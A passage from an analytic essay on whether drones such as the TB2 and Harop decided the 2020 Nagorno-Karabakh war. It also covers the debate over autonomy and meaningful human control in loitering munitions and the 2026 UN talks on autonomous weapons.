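In this war, drones helped the stronger side. Armenia spent $152 million on defence in 2000 and Azerbaijan spent $141 million, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending more than three times as much as Armenia. Azerbaijan also had Turkey's help, which Calcara and colleagues say included electronic warfare units, long-range artillery, aircraft for finding targets and skilled crews. They add that, according to some sources, Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign.

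If the thesis is right, Armenia should have had the most to gain from cheap drones. But it had only a modest fleet of reconnaissance drones and a locally made loitering munition, the HRESH, which EVN Report says it used in the war. As a last resort, it fired ballistic missiles.

Azerbaijan couldn't afford an air force like Israel's or America's, but drones gave it much of the same ability for far less money. Hecht calls this a strategic revolution and says drones could do the same for armed groups such as Hezbollah. He sees no revolution in tactics, because a well-run air force of that kind could have done at least as well with piloted jets and bigger bombs.

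Both arguments can be right. Cheap drones may narrow the military gap between a middle-sized state and a great power, and also increase a state's advantage over a neighbour that can afford far fewer of them.

#### Do they replace close combat?

The battle for Shusha is the best evidence that drones did not win the war. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines and climbed cliffs to reach the city. About 2,000 Armenian troops defended it with tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. Fog kept the drones from attacking these vehicles, so, according to Calcara and colleagues, the Azerbaijanis relied on rocket-propelled grenades, portable anti-tank missiles and artillery, and fought at close range in the streets. Armenia accepted the truce after the city fell.

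Soldiers also fought at close range elsewhere, sometimes from trenches only a few metres apart. Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 13 Battle of Hadrut* draws on interviews with Azerbaijani soldiers in March 2025 to describe another battle for a town, fought from 5 to 10 October. *Drones and Special Forces*, by the Baku-based writers Rustamzade and Valiyev (2022), names both as the war's decisive military factors. The two worked together, with special forces behind Armenian lines using lasers to mark targets for precision strikes.

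Still, the victory in the fog at Shusha shows only that Azerbaijan could win one battle without much help from drones. In the previous weeks, drones had destroyed the artillery and supplies that might have saved the city. Rubin never said that close combat had disappeared. Calcara and colleagues make a strong case against the general thesis, but this does not settle whether drones decided this war, because a weapon that fails against a well-prepared enemy can still be decisive against a badly prepared one.

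Their argument also applies less to the Harop than to the TB2, because they focus on drones with a take-off weight above 600 kg and a Harop weighs about 135 kg. The same limit applies to a follow-up paper, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), which uses radar engineering to assess whether large drones can beat modern air defences.

"Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War" concludes that today's large drones can't reliably evade air defenses. Being small helps only modestly, because the range at which a radar detects an object varies with the fourth root of how strongly the object reflects the signal. A drone that reflects one-sixteenth as much as another is still visible at half the distance. Radars often filter out slow objects, but engineers can change the filters. Flying low helps a drone hide behind the horizon or a hill, but less so if the radar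 is on a mast, a mountain or an aircraft. All this assumes a defender with modern, well-connected equipment, which Armenia didn't have.

#### Kofman's middle position

In *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, Kofman (2020) called the use of drones "an evolution more so than a revolution" in air power. He argued that aircraft had been devastating poorly defended armies for decades, and that the main change was that smaller states could now do it cheaply. He also wrote "It is no 1973", rejecting the comparison that Antal would later make.

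Kofman still took the threat from drones seriously. He admitted he had expected Armenian forces to do much better, partly because of the mountains. He now thought that cheap sensors had cancelled many of the benefits of terrain and camouflage, and that spreading troops out might do little against loitering munitions. He also thought large numbers of these weapons would challenge any air defence, even a modern one. Calcara and colleagues are more confident in air defences, based on their study of larger drones.

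Even so, Kofman doubted that Armenia could have won by fighting differently. It was outmatched in equipment and numbers, and had spent money on old Osa air defence systems from Jordan when it needed better air defences or jammers. The wider debate continued in a set of essays in *Defense & Security Analysis*. The introduction to the set, *Military technology and revolutions in warfare* (2023), reports a range of views on whether drones are revolutionary.

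### Was it the TB2 or the Harop?

Hecht's comparison with the July 2020 skirmish suggests the TB2 may have made the difference. He says adding it was the only change Azerbaijan made before the war.

The comparison between July and September is too weak to settle this. Drones had far fewer targets in a skirmish of a few days than in a 44-day offensive. The TB2 was also not the only change in September, when Azerbaijan had extensive Turkish support and was using An-2 biplanes as bait. The evidence that Armenian crews had coped in July is mostly a boast by their own general.

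Hecht's alternative explanation, that Azerbaijan used few loitering munitions in July, is at least as plausible, since Azerbaijan had few Harops to spare. The autumn campaign also suggests that Harops and TB2s worked best together, with Harops knocking out the longer-range missile batteries that threatened the TB2s.

### Ukraine and the Harop's return

Since 2022 the argument has mostly been about Ukraine. In the first weeks of the war there, Ukraine's TB2s hit Russian columns and air defences, but they became much less useful once Russia had organised its air defences and jamming. This fits what Calcara and colleagues had argued about large drones. Smaller drones then became far more important. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* finds that unmanned systems have reshaped the fighting at every level, from the individual soldier to strategic command.

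Analysts still disagree about whether drones have revolutionised warfare. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, credits Ukraine with driving a change in military doctrine. Mandle (2025), writing for the US Army War College, sees drones as a further step in the information revolution and argues that they haven't fundamentally changed how wars turn out. War on the Rocks' *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* accepts that squads now have abilities that only states used to have, but suggests that drones' dominance may reflect armies' failure to manoeuvre and combine their weapons properly. The article also revises some of its writers' earlier views.

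None of this shows that Rubin's account of 2020 is right, because drones could have revolutionised the war in Ukraine without having won the one in Karabakh. Ukraine and Russia use small drones in enormous numbers, and front-line units fly many of them. Azerbaijan had only a handful of TB2s and perhaps 230 loitering munitions.

The Harop reportedly returned to combat in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days. India said on 8 May that it had attacked Pakistani air defence radars and disabled an air defence system at Lahore. Pakistan said that India had sent Harops and that it had shot down 25 of them. If that number is right, Pakistan, which was better equipped than the Armenian forces, also defended itself much better against the Harop. But the number is a wartime claim, like the Armenian general's in July 2020. Both countries also used missiles and piloted aircraft, and neither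 took territory, so the fighting is better evidence of how armies use the Harop than of whether drones can win a war.

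## What did the war show about autonomous weapons, and how did campaigners use it?

Nobody has shown that any weapon in the 2020 war chose its own target. The Harop's maker says a person approves every strike, some analysts say the Harop can find a radar by itself, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Campaigners still used the war to argue for a treaty on autonomous weapons, mainly on the grounds that a person may approve a strike while knowing too little about the target to be in control of the strike.

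### Who approved the strikes?

Joël Postma, writing in the journal Atlantisch Perspectief, called the Harop an "anti-radiation weapon that autonomously homes in on radar emitters". Bode and Watts quote this description and his version of the biplane story, in which Armenian crews track the An-2s on radar. Once the radar is on, the Harop detects its signal, dives onto the source and explodes without anyone having to act.

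That version can be true only if the Harop carries a radar receiver. IAI's advertising for the Mini Harpy implies that the Harop doesn't. If so, somebody else located the radar and an operator then found it on camera. Bode and Watts don't settle the question. They write that the Harop is designed to home in on radar emissions, but also that IAI calls it "human in the loop" because it steers by camera. They conclude that it may be able to strike without human assessment, but that its users currently have a person approve strikes.

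Even a Harop with a radar receiver could have used the receiver only against targets that were transmitting. Those could include air defences, but not the guns, trucks and troops that loitering munitions attacked later in the war. To pick those out unaided, a weapon would need software that recognises objects in its video. Bode and Watts think all three of Azerbaijan's loitering munitions might have such software. But among the 24 weapons they catalogued, they found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, and neither is on their list of what Azerbaijan owned.

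The manufacturers' descriptions do little to clarify how autonomous these weapons are. Elbit calls the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that it strikes targets an operator has designated. One of its officials described the operator's part as "really just dragging an icon on the screen", though the operator can call off the attack until two seconds before impact. According to early press coverage, the Orbiter 1K could search an area, detect a target and destroy it independently. In a later account, an operator flew it or watched its video throughout.

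Footage can't show whether a Harop found its target by itself either, because the dive and explosion look the same when an operator chooses the target. Video from a TB2 drone circling overhead shows the hit but not the ground station. Video from the Harop's own camera suggests that the data link was working and that somebody could have been watching, but it doesn't show whether that person chose the target or accepted one that software had marked. To find out, investigators would need the weapons' data logs, the crews' instructions or candid interviews with the operators.

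### The bus in 2016

During fighting in April 2016, four years before the war, footage appeared online of what looked like a Harop over Nagorno-Karabakh. Artsrun Hovhannisyan, then the spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry, said a Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. Bode and Watts report that this may have been the first use of a loitering munition in combat. In 2018 Time magazine raised the idea that the seven were the first people ever killed by a "killer robot".

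The label doesn't fit the little that is known. The form of autonomy that Postma attributes to the Harop is anti-radiation homing, which could not have found a bus because a bus gives off no radar signal. Either an operator saw the bus on the video and chose it, which is how IAI says the Harop works, or the Harop had recognition software good enough to pick out a bus. The first is much more likely. Bode and Watts, however, say that it is difficult to judge without the details of the strike.

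A better question is how well the operator understood the target. Armenia itself said the passengers were military volunteers, so the operator may have judged correctly. But a bus of volunteers looks much like a bus of villagers from the air, and Bode and Watts could not establish what the operator knew.

### Approval without much control

Bode and Watts's report is about this gap between approving a strike and understanding it. The University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies published it in May 2023 with Article 36, a British campaign group that helped popularise the term "meaningful human control". Many campaigners want to write that standard into law, which would require a person to have enough knowledge, time and power to judge each use of force. The report draws on a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired between them, and on case studies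 of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

Bode and Watts accept that makers advertise most of these weapons as human in the loop, and that such weapons don't fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An operator far from the target depends on what the weapon's sensors and software show.
2. As the software takes over more of the work of finding, identifying and tracking targets, the operator does less of it, and approval can shrink to a quick gesture on a screen.
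3. The operator may then approve a strike without knowing enough to judge whether it is lawful, which makes control "more nominal than meaningful".
4. Armies go on using such weapons and makers go on calling this human control. If nobody objects, it becomes the accepted standard, and states measure the next weapon against it.

The war in Karabakh gives this argument little support. Bode and Watts say the quality of human control in the war is uncertain. They can't tell which type of loitering munition made which strike, and they have no example of an operator who approved a strike blindly. The argument may still be right, but the evidence for its third step has to come from elsewhere.

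How much control a loitering munition gives people also depends on what it is compared with. A gunner who fires a rocket at map coordinates can't see the target or call the rocket back, while a Harop operator can watch for hours and abort the attack. The Harop therefore allows more human control than the rocket, at least if operators use the time, but it may allow less than an attack by a soldier who can see the target directly.

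The last step is also open to dispute. The best-known allegation of this kind came in 2021, when a UN report suggested that the Kargu-2 might have attacked people in Libya without human control. The weapon's maker then stopped advertising it as autonomous and stressed the operator's role. Bode and Watts think the company changed its wording but probably not the weapon. This shows how little a maker's assurance is worth. But it also suggests that the standard still has some force, because the company evidently thought it would be harmed by appearing to do without human control.

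Bode and Watts raise three broader concerns about loitering munitions, and the war bears on each of them differently.

The first concern is uncertainty about when and where a weapon will strike and how people control that decision, and it is the one the evidence from the 2020 war can't resolve.

The second worry is the use of loitering munitions against people and in populated areas. Azerbaijan's Orbiter 1K was built partly to attack people. However, Bode and Watts don't know whether it or any other loitering munition struck a populated area in this war, and apparently none did in Libya. The worry about towns and cities is therefore based much more on Ukraine.

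The third is "wide area effects", which they use to mean both the blast of a large warhead and the size of the area in which a weapon might find something to attack. A circle with a radius of 200 km, the range they give for the Harop, covers about 126,000 square kilometres, more than the whole of Azerbaijan, but a Harop searches only its waiting area, and its camera sees only part of that at a time. The size of the area matters far more for a Harpy, which attacks any matching radar it finds there, than for a weapon with an attentive operator.

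Bode and Watts want states to agree a legally binding treaty. It would require humans to assess each target directly and in real time, and would limit how long, how far and in what surroundings these weapons can operate. States would have to keep machine learning out of the targeting functions, because it makes a weapon's choices harder to predict and explain. Weapons that select targets from sensor data could attack only objects that are military by nature, never people. Bode and Watts also ask states to publish more about how operators control these weapons and how they are trained, because this information is missing for the Karabakh war.

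### Civilian deaths and arms sales

Someone can object to the Harop's use in this war without believing that it was autonomous. Critics also commonly object that drones kill civilians and that governments sell them to the wrong people.

Loitering munitions were not the main cause of civilian deaths. Amnesty International's *In the Line of Fire* (2021), which Bode and Watts cite as evidence that the fighting reached populated areas, investigated unlawful strikes by both sides. It mainly blamed ballistic missiles, unguided rockets and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. A law against weapons that choose their own targets would not have prevented those attacks, because people chose where to fire.

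The separate case against selling arms to Azerbaijan depends on how it is likely to use them, so it applies to Israeli ballistic missiles and Turkish TB2s as much as to the Harop. An embargo could have kept Harops out of the war even if everyone agreed that people controlled them perfectly.

Campaigners sometimes conflate these issues. The clearest example is Connolly's *Loitering munitions with autonomous capabilities used in Ukraine*, which set out the reaction of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, to Russia's attacks on Kyiv with the Iranian-made Shahed-136. Connolly described civilian casualties, a hit on a residential building and what looked like a second strike timed to kill rescuers. She then said that such weapons showed a trend towards greater autonomy, and called for a treaty to ensure meaningful human control.

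The attacks were terrible, but Connolly attributes autonomy only to the Shahed's flight. A drone can fly itself to an apartment block without having selected it as the target. The word "autonomous" causes the same confusion between flight and target selection when it is applied to the Harop.

### What the sceptics say

The American political scientist Michael Horowitz said at the time that fears of "slaughterbots" were overstated. The word comes from a 2017 campaign film in which swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt people down. Azerbaijan had no such weapons. Its TB2s were remotely piloted, and its loitering munitions, according to their makers, waited for someone's approval before attacking. If that is accurate, the war demonstrated remote control, and its results are little evidence of how a weapon would behave without a person supervising it, including whether it would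 obey the law.

The best reply is that operator-controlled loitering munitions may be easy to make autonomous. An army that owns one already has the airframe, the camera and the warhead. If it can add software that recognises tanks, removing the operator's approval might be a small technical change. Enemy jamming gives it a reason to make that change, because an autonomous weapon doesn't need a data link that can be jammed. Karabakh matters to this argument because success there made loitering munitions more attractive to other armies. But the argument is a prediction about later weapons, so it needs evidence from later wars.

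### How a claim drifts

Writers who cite Bode and Watts are not always as cautious as they are. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) wrote *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* to warn machine-learning researchers about military uses of their work. They cite Bode and Watts when introducing loitering munitions as one of the most established types of autonomous weapon. Two sentences later they write that these weapons typically "do not require human control or oversight after launch/takeoff".

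Bode and Watts report nearly the opposite, that makers advertise most loitering munitions as requiring a person's approval. The 2024 paper's description fits the Harpy, which the paper goes on to discuss, but not the Harop as IAI sells it. A reader of that passage who then learned that Azerbaijan had used dozens of loitering munitions could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the Karabakh war was fought with autonomous weapons.

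Simmons-Edler and colleagues add some of the missing caution a paragraph later, where they admit that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what these weapons can do and whether anyone has used them without human oversight. Elsewhere they complain that "human in the loop" increasingly means a person pressing a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why, which is much closer to Bode and Watts's argument.

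The campaigners' main argument doesn't depend on the mistake. They fear that replacing soldiers with machines will make wars politically easier to start, since fewer of the attacker's own people will die. Remote-controlled weapons could have that effect too. Karabakh doesn't fit this argument well, because Azerbaijan had the drones and still suffered heavy losses.

### The treaty talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. By early September 2026 more than 70 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now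 support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots.

The expert group finished its work that month. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states reached consensus and that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, called this an important step. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) calls the result "heavily watered-down". Both descriptions can be true, since a text that every state must accept will tend to be weak.

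Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions don't create binding law. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year running. The resolution received 163 votes in favour, up from 156 in the same committee a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

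The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates spent the week in informal session. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by 2028.

According to Løvold, supporters gave up one element after another during the last night to win over Russia and the United States. By two in the morning the text no longer promised a treaty, only that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without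 settling its content or whether it would be binding.

The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) presents this as the start of work on an international agreement, though one far short of what many states wanted, and reports that Human Rights Watch found it "disappointing". Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments have done this before, bypassing the CCW to ban cluster munitions through the Oslo Process in 2008. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan had joined the cluster munitions ban when they went to war in 2020.

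Newer wars seem to have displaced Karabakh in the public case for a treaty. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, names Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and Africa's civil wars as the conflicts behind the latest calls for one. Even if the talks succeed, the result might not affect the Harop. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human approval would not cover it if its users operate it the way IAI describes. The rules that Bode and Watts propose could restrict it, because they address how long and how far such weapons can roam and how carefully a person must assess each target.
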